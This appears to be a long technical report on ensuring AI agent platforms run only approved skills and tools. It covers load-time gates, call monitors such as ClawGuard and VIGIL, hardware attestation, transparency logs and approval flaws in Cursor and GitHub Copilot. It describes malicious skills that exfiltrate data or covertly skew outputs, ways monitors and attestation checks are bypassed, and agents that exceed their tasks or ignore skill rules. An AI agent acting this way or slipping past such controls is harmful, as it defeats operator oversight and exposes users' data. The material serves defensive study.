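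The next day the publisher releases the update that sends invoices to an outside address. If the publisher's key isn't in the trust root, step 2 rejects the update. If the key is there but the publisher has no authority to attest skills, step 6 rejects a manifest marked DECLARED. If the publisher leaves out that marking, the update loads as UNVERIFIED, with a prompt for every irreversible action.

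Metere tested the runtime on 9,724 messages generated by ten model families, about half of them hostile. The open-source version caught 76.3% of the hostile messages with a false alarm rate of 0.0%, and a fuller version caught 80.2% with a false alarm rate of 0.6%. Metere reports that the runtime caught every hostile message that contained a real fault, and attributes the misses to messages that contained none, for instance because the model had refused to write one. A larger set of simulated runs tested only the comparison of logs with actual changes. Neither experiment measured how many prompts the verification levels save, which is the main practical benefit Metere claims.

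### Other places to put the check

Other designs put the check elsewhere or compare the agent's actions with something other than a manifest. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that inspects skills before their first use and then applies rules to each tool call. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, in public preview in April 2026, handles traffic to MCP servers.

| Design | Where it checks | What it compares | Measured effect | Cost |
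| - | - | - | - | - |
| ClawGuard (Zhao and colleagues) | Before a skill's first use and before each tool call | The skill with an earlier verdict; the call with rules for the task | Average defence rate against malicious skill files rose from 56.7% to 86.7% | About 5% more tokens, and some lost tasks |
| *VIGIL* | Outside the agent, before a call takes effect | The whole run so far with the skill's written rules | Caught 69 of 72 runs that broke a rule, with 8 false alarms in 80 others | 4.38 seconds per run |
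| Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft) | Between the MCP client and its servers | Tool definitions with known attack patterns; each call with a policy | Only the test without the toolkit, described above | Under a millisecond per call for the policy check |
| Exec approvals (OpenClaw) | On the machine that executes the command | The command with an allowlist or a user's approval | No figures in the documentation | Prompts for the user |

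ClawGuard comes closest to a load check. It uses a language model to classify each new skill as safe or unsafe, and stores the result. It inspects a skill again after any modification, so the old result doesn't cover a silent update. This requires the stored list to identify skills by digest. *ClawGuard* also mentions a mandatory user confirmation in its introduction, but the algorithm has no such step between the model's classification and the allowlist. "Approved" may therefore mean only that a model classified the skill as safe. A company could keep the mechanism and replace the model's classification with a lookup in its own approved set.

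The quality of ClawGuard's verdicts depends on the agent's model. Zhao and colleagues also tested ClawGuard on 283 malicious or suspicious skills from a public marketplace. It stopped 94% of attempts to steal data with the strongest models but only 67% with the weakest, compared with 41% when the weakest ran without ClawGuard. Because ClawGuard uses the agent's own model to inspect skills and write the rules, a weak model weakens both the agent and ClawGuard.

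ClawGuard's rules for calls also differ from Metere's. Before the first tool call, the model derives a list of permitted folders, servers and commands from the user's request, and the user confirms it. A skill whose manifest lets it read the whole finance folder might then get access to only one file. Fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored keys, take priority over the list.

OpenClaw's exec approvals are the most concrete of these mechanisms, because they operate on the machine where the command runs and can check the program's resolved path. However, the allowlist matches programs by location and arguments, so if someone replaced a program at the same path, the replacement would still match the entry. An option called auto-allow also allows any program that a known skill refers to. OpenClaw describes this as a convenience for trusted environments and advises users who need strict control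 to leave it off. If OpenClaw needs to show a prompt but cannot, it denies the command by default.

OpenClaw also lets its owner turn off approval prompts by loosening both the platform's settings and those on the host machine. Metere's guidelines prohibit any such switch. An auditor who finds one should ask who can use it and whether the log shows that they did.

Microsoft's toolkit scans tool descriptions before they reach the model, checks each call against a written policy, and inspects the server's response. It only partially handles unregistered MCP servers, which are what a company trying to run only approved components would worry about. It also evaluates calls one at a time, so it can miss a harmful sequence of permitted calls.

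*VIGIL* is designed to check sequences of calls. A model first translates the skill's written rules into formal statements, such as "every deployment command must follow a successful version check". A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then checks the pending call and everything before it against those rules. This approach caught 95.8% of the violations in a test where two systems that judge only single calls caught 47.2% and 55.6%. Each run takes 4.38 seconds. The solver accounts for 0.27 seconds, and nearly all the rest is the translation, which a platform could do once and store.

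Storing the translation would also help with verification. The false alarms came from mistakes in the translation. One rule applied only to bulk calendar changes, but the model left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged a single rescheduled meeting. If reviewers approved the formal statements along with the skill, they could correct such mistakes, and everyone would know which rules had been in force.

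The same monitor found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs with published skill bundles. In one of them, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was missing or out of date, but the agent continued after its version check failed. Even if every component had been an approved version, the run would still have broken a rule that reviewers had read and relied on.

### Tool integrity

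In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the property these designs are meant to achieve "tool integrity". It requires the system to confine each skill, plugin or script to "its declared interface and documented behavior". A component has tool integrity if the platform prevents it from reading unrelated files, contacting undeclared servers, changing stored data beyond its documented scope, or running commands its function doesn't need.

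This requirement is stronger than *R* ⊆ *A*. An image generator with a hidden routine that reads the user's keys could be on the approved list, with a matching digest, and still violate this requirement. Qu and colleagues rated eleven defences. The six general defences left tool integrity out, since their designers assumed that tools do what they claim to do. The five built for OpenClaw achieved it partially, mostly through sandboxes, scans and rules. The ratings are Qu and colleagues' judgements in a position paper, not results from a common test, but they are consistent with what the designers claim for their own defences.

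Scripts are the main reason for the shortfall, since a gate on tool calls can't detect what a script does once it has started. *VIGIL* missed a violation in which a script created an archive without the intended encryption and then deleted the original file, because the monitor detected only that the agent had started the script. A platform that uses declared powers should therefore also have the operating system enforce them on the script's process, so that "invoice-check" can't reach an outside server even from its own code.

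### Do people read the prompts?

In many of these designs, a person approves or rejects any request that the rules don't cover. Critics reply that people approve such requests out of habit, and a fair amount of evidence now supports this.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than others. The sample isn't representative, and people may underreport careless habits, but the findings suggest that knowing about the risks isn't enough to make people check.

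*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

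Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts under time pressure, so a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than trust. Something similar may happen in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' proposed code changes early on and 36.8% later, while approval of people's changes fell. The study didn't look at permission prompts, and better agents could explain some of the increase, but reviewers also put less effort into their comments.

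Metere accepts the objection and uses it to argue for verification levels. If "invoice-check" sends forty payment reminders, an UNVERIFIED version triggers forty approval prompts, while a DECLARED version that lists sending reminders among its powers triggers none. People then have fewer requests to consider, and those that remain are more unusual.

Fewer prompts may not lead to better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to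 10.9, but the participants who set them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants approved 133 at the time.

Eighteen actions are probably too few to tire people as much as a working week would, and company reviewers should write better rules than people who are new to the task. Still, the study shows that an "ask" rule postpones the decision to a moment when people may make worse decisions.

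The objection has little force against the load check, which needs no prompt because reviewers have already decided what to approve and the gate only compares each component with their list. It becomes serious if the platform lets users approve unlisted components themselves, since one absent-minded click then puts a component in use without review. The platform can prevent this by refusing unlisted components and sending them to the reviewers. Where a product has central settings, as Claude Code does, those can take the choice away from users.

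ClawGuard's results suggest how well agents can work when the platform checks their calls without asking a person for approval. When every request for approval was denied, agents kept 87.4% of their original performance on ordinary tasks, compared with 95.1% when up to three approvals were allowed per task. Without approvals, they kept 94.9% on programming tasks but only 78.5% on web tasks. A company whose agents mostly write code could reasonably deny everything its rules don't cover, while one whose agents browse the web would need better rules or some human decisions.

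### Harm within the approved powers

A component can also do harm without exceeding its powers. Zhao and colleagues describe six attacks that ClawGuard failed to stop. In one, a skill for reviewing websites contained an instruction to skip the review for sustainable-energy sites and give them a high score. In another, a document skill deleted paragraphs that mentioned terms such as "climate" or "diversity". The instructions looked like company policy, and the tool calls were the kind each task normally needs.

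Metere acknowledges the same limit. The gate checks an action's type and target but not its content, so it would let "invoice-check" post a false total to the accounts channel. Qu and colleagues note that sandboxes don't help either, because they can't prevent unintended actions within the permissions they grant. Such actions can happen without an attacker. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that did more than they were asked while respecting every permission.

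The objection is correct, but it is a problem for tool integrity more than for *R* ⊆ *A*. Declared powers still limit the damage. A compromised "invoice-check" could mislead the accountants, but it couldn't send the invoices to a stranger if the platform enforces its network limits. Rules derived from the task can narrow the tool's powers further, and rules about sequences of actions catch some misuse of the remaining powers.

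A gate also works only if nobody has tampered with the parts it relies on. Metere's design assumes that no attacker has compromised the signing key, the runtime program or the log storage, and ClawGuard's assumes that nobody has altered the system's configuration. The operator may have good reason to make these assumptions, but a customer who receives only the platform's own log can't confirm them.

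## The view that proof must come from outside the platform

A platform can report perfect compliance while running unapproved components. A mistake in the gate may also affect the log, an intruder may have replaced both, or the company that runs the platform may be lying. People who hold this view therefore want evidence that the platform could not have produced alone.

### Why the platform's own report is weak evidence

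Suppose a firm that checks invoices for other companies tells its customers that its agents run only approved skills. It sends them a signed log in which every load of "invoice-check" has the approved digest. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, explains that this proves little because the platform being checked produces the evidence. The signature shows which key signed the log, but not the state of the machine that wrote it. Someone who controls the runtime can disable a safety filter, or swap the model for a cheaper one, and the log will still pass every signature check.

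The operator can inspect its own machines, but a customer or regulator usually sees only the results. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who offers an agent online and advertises a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's actions and answers. Users can't tell whether the guardrail runs, and the developer won't let them inspect the agent because its prompts are trade secrets. This also hurts honest developers, because dishonest ones can make the same claim.

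Outside evidence can come from a chip whose signing key the operator can't extract, or from a public log that outsiders copy and compare so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed.

### Attestation step by step

An attestation is a signed, hardware-rooted report of the software a machine has loaded. Many computers can produce one with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and registers.

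1. Before an item loads, software that is already running computes the item's digest, known as its measurement.
2. That software adds the measurement to a list and also sends it to the chip. The chip extends a register by the rule new = H(old, measurement), where H is a cryptographic hash function. No command sets the register to a chosen value, and only a restart returns it to its starting value.
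3. An outside verifier sends the platform a nonce, which is a fresh random value.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with the nonce. This signed statement is a quote.
5. The platform sends the verifier the quote and the list.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then puts the listed measurements through the same rule. If the result equals the signed register value, the list is accurate, and the verifier can compare each measurement with the approved set.

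Real digests are too long to work through by hand, so this example replaces the hash function with a toy rule: multiply the old value by 31, add the measurement, and keep the last three digits. The register starts at 0.

| Item, in loading order | Measurement | Calculation | Register |
| - | - | - | - |
| Runtime | 214 | 31 × 0 + 214 = 214 | 214 |
| Policy file | 587 | 31 × 214 + 587 = 7,221 | 221 |
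| "invoice-check" | 902 | 31 × 221 + 902 = 7,753 | 753 |

Suppose the operator swaps in a laxer policy file, whose measurement is 140. The register goes from 214 to 774 and then to 896, and the chip signs 896. If the operator sends the old list, the verifier calculates 753, which doesn't match the signed value. If the operator sends the true list, the verifier gets 896, but 140 isn't an approved measurement. The order also matters, because loading the original policy file after the skill would give 203 instead of 753.

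The operator could still cheat under the toy rule by measuring one more item with the value 977, which brings the register back to 753. Nobody knows a practical way to find such an item for a real hash function such as SHA-256.

Something also has to measure the first item. In *RFC 9334*, the internet standards body's description of attestation architecture, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a computer that starts from code in read-only memory. That code measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel could in turn measure an application. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust the code's manufacturer.

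A TPM records only what other software sends it, so if one stage runs an item without measuring it, the register won't show that item. A verifier can therefore trust the runtime's entries only if an earlier stage measured the runtime and somebody has checked that this version of the runtime measures everything it loads.

### The roles in RFC 9334

Birkholz and colleagues separate the party that produces evidence from the party that judges it.

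| Role | What it does | In the invoice example |
| - | - | - |
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The machine that runs the agent platform |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The reviewers who approved the components |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence under a written policy | An independent auditor |
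| Relying Party | Uses the verdict to make a decision | The customer, who sends the invoices or withholds them |

Each policy also has an owner who sets its rules. One organisation may hold several roles, and an auditor should find out which ones the operator holds. If the operator supplies the expected measurements, a successful check shows only that the platform runs what the operator wants. To test *R* ⊆ *A*, the verifier needs the approved set from the reviewers, with the date of each approval.

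The verdict can reach the customer in two ways. In the "passport model", the platform obtains a verdict from the verifier and shows it to any number of customers. In the "background-check model", the platform gives its evidence to the customer, who forwards it to a verifier. The passport model takes less work for a platform with thousands of customers, but the customers have to decide how old a verdict they will accept. The background-check model lets each customer insist on a new quote.

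Verifiers can also fail to check freshness. Sokolov passed a quote to Project Veraison, an open-source reference verifier, which returned the verdict "affirming". It returned the same verdict when he presented the old quote in a new session, because it checked the signature and the register values but didn't compare the nonce. A platform could have saved a quote before an unapproved change and presented it afterwards. Sokolov's fix makes the signed nonce visible to the verifier's policy and adds a rule that compares it with the current session's nonce, so Veraison rejects the old quote. In the rest of the source code, he found the same omission in the other TPM scheme, but the three schemes he examined for other hardware had the check. Sokolov used an emulated TPM, but this hardly affects the finding because the flaw was in the verifier.

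The customer also needs to know that the attested machine is the one that receives the data. Otherwise an operator could get quotes from a compliant machine and process the invoices on another. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) states that the connection has to tie the attested properties to the endpoint that receives the client's data. Commonly, the signed report includes the digest of the machine's public key. The customer then uses that key to set up encryption, so another machine can't read the invoices unless the attested software forwards them.

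### What an agent platform would have to measure

For an agent platform, the list would need at least these entries:

- the runtime, including the gate, because it makes all the later entries;
- the policy file and other settings, including the approved set and any switch that turns off prompts;
- each skill's complete folder, with its written instructions;
- every script and hook, and any program that one of them starts;
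- the dependencies, such as the language interpreter, its libraries and any packages that the platform fetches at startup.

Commercial attestation often covers much less. Many cloud services use confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the cloud provider's software can't read it. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that customers of such services often get evidence about the hardware and the machine's state at launch, but little or none about the code that runs inside it afterward.

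Launch evidence may be enough for a server that runs one fixed program, but an agent platform keeps loading components after startup. An agent might open a skill's instruction file an hour later, and those instructions can change what the agent does next. The operating system treats this as reading a document. No new program starts, so a system that measures only programs does not record the file.

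Jin and colleagues' design illustrates the gap. They measure a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail, but not the developer's private agent, which the wrapper then loads. This suits their purpose, since it proves that the guardrail ran and keeps the agent secret. They warn that an unmeasured agent able to run commands inside the protected environment might bypass the guardrail, and suggest limiting the agent to text that can't execute. That would protect the guardrail, but it would do little to establish *R* ⊆ *A*, because a skill's instructions are also text that can't execute.

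Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, makes the same objection to hardware attestation in general. An agent certified to write and test code might acquire a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and a certificate that identifies only the agent would remain valid. Zhou's certificates therefore contain a hash of the agent's complete tool set, covering each tool's identity, version, code digest and permissions. The platform recomputes this hash while the agent runs and refuses access if it differs from the certificate. For a closed-source tool or a remote MCP server without its own attestation, the code digest covers only the public description, so the provider could change the underlying program unnoticed.

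The runtime can conveniently measure each component during the load check, which already computes a digest of the component's protected copy. The runtime could add that digest to the register before the model receives any of the text. The digest has to cover the configuration too.

Agents load different skills in a different order each day, so the verifier can't expect one fixed final value. It has to replay the whole list and look up every entry. But one quote at the end of a session covers everything the runtime measured since the last restart. A restart clears the register, so the auditor also needs a quote from just before each restart. Otherwise, an operator could load an unapproved skill, restart and present a list that omits it.

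### Transparency logs and their proofs

Attestation shows one customer what one machine loaded, but not whether other customers saw the same approved set or whether somebody added a backdated approval after an incident. A transparency log, a public record that can only grow, addresses both problems. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify such a log for the certificates that identify websites, and note that the mechanism could hold any form of data. For an agent platform, the entries could be runtime releases, component approvals and withdrawals of approval.

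The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains, called the root. This is a tree of seven entries, where each number stands for an entry's hash:

```
              root
            /      \
          k          l
        /   \      /   \
       g     h    i     7
      / \   / \  / \
     1   2 3   4 5   6
```

Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that the approval of "invoice-check" is entry 4. The auditor has the approval and the signed root, and the log supplies an inclusion proof made up of hash 3, g and l. The auditor hashes the approval to get hash 4, combines it with hash 3 to get h, combines g with h to get k, and combines k with l. If the result equals the root, the log contains the approval.

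Each additional level doubles the number of entries and adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With 32-byte hashes, the proof is about 640 bytes, and the auditor doesn't have to download the other entries.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three entries. That root was the hash of g and hash 3. The log now supplies hash 3, hash 4, g and l. The auditor rebuilds the old root from g and hash 3, then uses all four values to rebuild the new one. If both match, no one has altered or deleted the first three approvals. For a million entries, this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

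A log makes a bad approval visible to people who monitor its entries but doesn't prevent it, so someone has to do the monitoring. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different clients, and each version could have valid proofs. Auditors can catch this by comparing signed roots with each other, since two different roots for the same number of entries prove that the log has more than one version.

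Logging approvals doesn't stop a platform from running unapproved components either. The customer's software links the log to what the platform runs, because it can refuse to send data unless the platform attests to components that are in the log.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses this combination at large scale in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a design in which a device sends a request only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. Apple committed to publishing each production release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaced it. Outsiders could wait up to three months to examine software that is already handling requests, but Apple can't remove a release from the log without being detected.

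Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download the programs in each release and run a release on an ordinary Mac. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions PCC. The audit is useful because a log doesn't show who can access the signing keys or how new machines join.

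When Apple announced PCC, the security company Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that the attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple filled the RFC 9334 roles of Endorser and Reference Value Provider, operated the attesters and wrote the verification software on the phone. PCC gave users a lot more assurance against a bug or a rogue employee, but less against Apple as a whole.

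Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The new workloads include agents that use tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and Google Cloud says the software on the host machines is open source.

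This partly answers Trail of Bits, because a false attestation for those components would now need keys from more than one company. Apple still decides which software its devices trust. The protections were also incomplete at the announcement. Apple said it would add them gradually over the summer preview, and publish an updated security guide and details of its research programme later in the year. A customer should therefore confirm which protections are active before relying on them.

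PCC is easier to verify than most agent platforms because Apple approves all the software and publishes it in complete releases. A company whose staff add skills every week would have to log each approval and have the runtime measure each skill as it loads.

### Attested agents and their cost

Jin and colleagues built an attested version of the OpenClaw agent on Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments on Amazon's servers. Each attestation report contains the measurement of the wrapper program and a digest of the user's message and the agent's answer, so a user can check that a given answer passed through the guardrail. In simulated attacks, the check caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 altered reports and all 100 altered answers.

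Generating answers and running the guardrail took roughly 25% to 38% longer with the enclave, though times varied widely between requests. The enclave also needs a server with more memory, which costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, but that is still only about $138 for a month of continuous use. The model itself ran behind an outside company's interface, so users had to decide separately whether to trust that company.

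*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) covers much more of the platform. Its system, Omega, places many agents in one confidential virtual machine, because starting a separate one for each agent takes about 18 seconds. The processor measures a small trusted monitor at launch. The monitor provides a virtual TPM, which records the rest of the platform as it starts. Omega measures each agent's code, policy and model when an application first uses them, and the input, the user's policy and the result for every request. The report also includes the customer's nonce.

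Omega saves time by keeping the measurements of parts that don't change. A customer attests the platform only once, and the report on each later request combines the stored measurements with new ones for that request. Omega also checks each call to an MCP tool against a policy, but it doesn't trust or protect outside services.

*EnclaveX* (2026) presents a system for confidential AI in general and attests the processor, the graphics chip and the application.

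| System | What it attests | Measured cost |
| - | - | - |
| OpenClaw in an enclave (Jin and colleagues) | Wrapper program with guardrail, message and answer | 25–38% more latency; about 98 milliseconds per report and 5 to verify it |
| Omega (Bodea and colleagues) | Platform, graphics chip, model, agent, policies, input and result | Performance matched that of deployments without confidential hardware |
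| *EnclaveX* | Processor, graphics chip and application | 1.18 seconds in total, about 1% more than without the application |
| Capability certificates (Zhou) | Hash of the complete tool set, with no hardware required | 97 microseconds to verify |

The delays seem acceptable for work that already takes an agent several minutes. Maintaining the approved measurements is probably the larger burden, since every update to the runtime or a library changes a digest, and somebody has to review the new version before the verifier can accept it.

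Some systems use the word "attested" without a hardware report of loaded code. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, the word refers to a signed document that each MCP server publishes, and a server with a valid document could still be running any code. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes attesting agents' observed behavior on a computing cluster instead of what they loaded. The design assumes that the defender controls the cluster's scheduler and verifier, so it helps an operator more than an outsider who doubts the operator.

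Zhou also offers a way to check, without special hardware, which model ran. The verifier repeats a random sample of the agent's recorded requests on the declared model and compares the answers. If a different model produced a share ε of the answers, and each comparison would expose it, *n* checks would all pass with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 100 successful checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3%. After 1,000, it is below 0.3%. These checks limit how often the operator could have cheated but can't rule out cheating, and a single unapproved run violates *R* ⊆ *A*. Models also don't always give the same answer to the same request, and Zhou found that consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models.

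### How far to trust the hardware

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that weakened some attestation hardware. The makers replied that their products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access to the machine. The design by Bodea and colleagues does not cover physical attacks either.

The makers' reply is reasonable if the customer fears remote intruders or other tenants of the same cloud. It is much less reassuring if the customer distrusts the operator and the operator owns the machine. Attestation gives stronger evidence when the agent company rents its servers, because the cloud provider's staff, not the agent company's, have physical access. The customer then has to trust the cloud provider, as Jin and colleagues trust Amazon. Birkholz and colleagues mention that the verifier could instead accept only specific devices known to be in a secure place. Apple's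 hardware ledger serves a similar purpose.

Attestation always requires some trust. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of a successful attestation depends on the design of the protected environment, an up-to-date list of expected measurements, and the hardware vendor's own attestation service. Even so, producing a false report would require a flaw in the hardware or the help of another company, which makes it much harder than editing a log.

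### When an approved component behaves badly

Attestation can show that the platform loaded version 7 of "invoice-check" and that its digest was in the approved set. The attestation report would still be valid if the reviewers had missed a hidden routine in that version.

Jin and colleagues found that their attested content guardrail caught 54% of unsafe content and that 41% of its alarms were false. A user with a valid proof would know that the guardrail had run, but not that the answer was safe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and build an agent that gets past it. The researchers therefore insist that nobody should advertise the proof as "proof of safety".

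Omega has the same limit. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves according to its measurement once the platform has validated it, and they don't try to defend against later compromise. A correctly measured runtime may still have a flaw that lets a malicious document take control of it. The register would stay the same, because the attacker loaded nothing that the runtime measured.

This objection defeats any claim that attestation is evidence of good behaviour, but *R* ⊆ *A* concerns only what ran. If reviewers later find that they approved a harmful skill, the attested lists will show which sessions loaded it, and the operator can't shorten the lists to make the incident look smaller.

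## Whether an approval still covers what actually runs

A platform runs a component many times after reviewers approve it, so it needs an identifier, such as a name or a digest, to recognise what they approved. Anything the identifier doesn't cover can change while the approval stays valid. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls the general failure "checked once, trusted forever". One of its examples is a packaged skill or plugin whose signature the platform checks at installation and then relies on for every later use.

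### Six identifiers and what they leave out

This table lists the identifiers for files on the user's own machine from weakest to strongest. A digest of tool descriptions comes last because it covers only text, and it matters mostly for servers on other people's machines.

| Identifier | Example | What can change while the approval stays valid |
| - | - | - |
| Label | "invoice-check" | Everything else, including the program, its settings and its publisher |
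| Web address or launch command | One server's address; "run the package invoice-tools" | The program behind the address; the package or file that the command starts |
| Version number | invoice-tools 2.4.1 | The files, if somebody can reuse the number; often the dependencies |
| Digest of the files | 9f2c… | Dependencies fetched separately; settings kept elsewhere; linked web pages |
| Digest of the files and dependencies | One value for the manifest, the code and every library | Settings kept elsewhere; anything the program downloads while it runs |
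| Digest of a server's tool descriptions | One value for the whole list of tools | The server's program, its dependencies and its answers |

Even the most complete digest helps only if the gate compares it with the digest that reviewers approved. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* describes MCP releases in which a single hash covers the manifest, code and dependencies, but the platform accepts any later release that the publisher signs.

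Stronger identifiers create more work. Suppose a tool server has 40 dependencies that each change four times a year. A digest that covers them all could change 160 times a year, while the server's own version number might change only four times. A company can limit this to 12 reviews a year by taking the updates in monthly batches, but it may then run a library with a known flaw for up to a month longer.

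### Cursor and the approval that followed a name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. A Cursor project can include a file that lists MCP servers, with a name, a command and arguments for each. Programmers usually share a project through a repository, so one person's edit to this file reaches everyone who works on the project.

Cursor asked for the user's approval the first time an entry appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136*, a report for the security company Check Point, that Cursor tied that approval only to the entry's name. If somebody later replaced an approved, harmless command with any other command under the same name, Cursor ran the new command without a prompt whenever the user opened the project.

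Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. The CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rates its severity 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed write access to the shared repository or the user's own files. A 4 August assessment by the US agency CISA lists no exploitation.

Since the fix, any change to an entry, even an added space, brings back the approval prompt. Cursor's release notes did not specifically mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version themselves to confirm that it fixed the flaw. A customer who read only the release notes would have had no reason to ask whether earlier approvals had covered what ran.

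This case supports the view that the platform must check components when they run, because the harmful change would come after an honest approval and wouldn't pass through any store. But Cursor already had a check of sorts, and it failed because it compared the wrong thing.

Defenders of admission control can fairly argue that, in a company's own projects, the shared project file was never a controlled store. The company would have caught the changed command if it had defined its servers centrally or reviewed every edit to that file. These measures don't help a developer who opens somebody else's project, because the file comes with it.

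The fix compares only the entry, so if the entry starts a script, the comparison doesn't detect edits to that script. A digest of the script would cover those edits. The prompt also still leaves the decision to the developer instead of the company's reviewers.

### GitHub Copilot's move from names to addresses and commands

In September 2025 GitHub let companies using its coding assistant, Copilot, upload a registry of MCP servers and choose a "Registry only" policy, which blocks every server outside the registry. Without that policy, the registry is only a list of recommendations. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* listed as a "known limitation" that the policy compared only the server's ID for local servers. GitHub said that in October it would also compare command paths, arguments and environment variables.

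The registry policy doesn't seem to have reached that point. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* still describes comparing names or IDs, a check users can get round by editing configuration files. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* lists the registry method as a public preview that is "not prioritized for development", and instead recommends a file of managed settings that users can't override.

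GitHub added MCP allowlists to its enterprise managed settings in August 2026. An administrator can approve a remote server by its address, a local server by its exact command and arguments, or any server by its name. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* says name matching is for convenience and is "not a security control", since users can rename servers. A configuration that Copilot can't verify doesn't run.

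Microsoft's editor VS Code applies two further rules that reduce the risk of approving servers by name. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, if the allowlist contains any command rules, a local server must match one of them, and a matching name isn't enough. Address rules have the same effect for remote servers. VS Code also repeats the comparison after filling in any variables. For example, if a command contains a placeholder for a folder that the developer's settings supply, the editor checks the completed command, which is what it will run.

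People can write the same address in several ways, so software needs to standardize addresses before comparing them. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, its software converts the host name to lower case, removes the standard port number, decodes encoded characters and puts international names into one standard form. It also stops a wildcard in the host name from matching part of the path. A wildcard rule still approves every server that fits the pattern, including any that their owner adds later.

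These measures are an improvement, but they only tie an approval to an address or a command instead of a label. In GitHub's own sample configuration, one approved command runs "@playwright/mcp@latest", a package for controlling a web browser. The command must match exactly, but "latest" refers to whichever release is newest, so the code that runs can change without a new approval. The same sample requires a plugin by name and turns on automatic updates for the marketplace that supplies it.

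Administrators can use the same settings more strictly by writing an exact version into the command, turning off automatic updates, and tying a plugin marketplace to one recorded state of its repository.

GitHub's experience mainly supports checking components at run time, because a list of approved names restricted very little until the software compared something users couldn't retype. People who prefer admission control can reply that the allowlist still needs a store of reviewed packages. Approving an exact command approves exact code only if the command can fetch only packages that have been reviewed.

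### Versions that change at each start

Noma Security's complaint about MCP servers that fetch the newest package each time the agent loads applies to any command that does the same. Suppose reviewers approve such a command on Monday, when the newest release is 1.4.0, and the publisher releases 1.5.0 on Wednesday. On Thursday, a developer whose session has been open since Monday is still using 1.4.0, while a colleague who started a session that morning is using 1.5.0. The allowlist accepts both sessions because both used the approved command, but reviewers have seen only 1.4.0.

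Writing "1.4.0" into the command fixes the package's version, but perhaps not the versions of the libraries it depends on. A package often allows a range, such as any release of a library from 3.0 up to 4.0, and the installer picks one when it runs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists compromised dependencies as one way a trusted server can become harmful. A lock file records the exact version of every library, usually with a digest. The company can then install everything once, check the digests, and have the command start the installed copy, so nothing needs to be downloaded when a session begins.

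Help Net Security reports that Noma recommends pinning MCP servers so that they can't silently update to a poisoned release. The best argument for floating versions is that security fixes arrive without anyone having to act. Pinning still seems right for a company that has to show which version ran, provided somebody watches for security releases and can approve one quickly.

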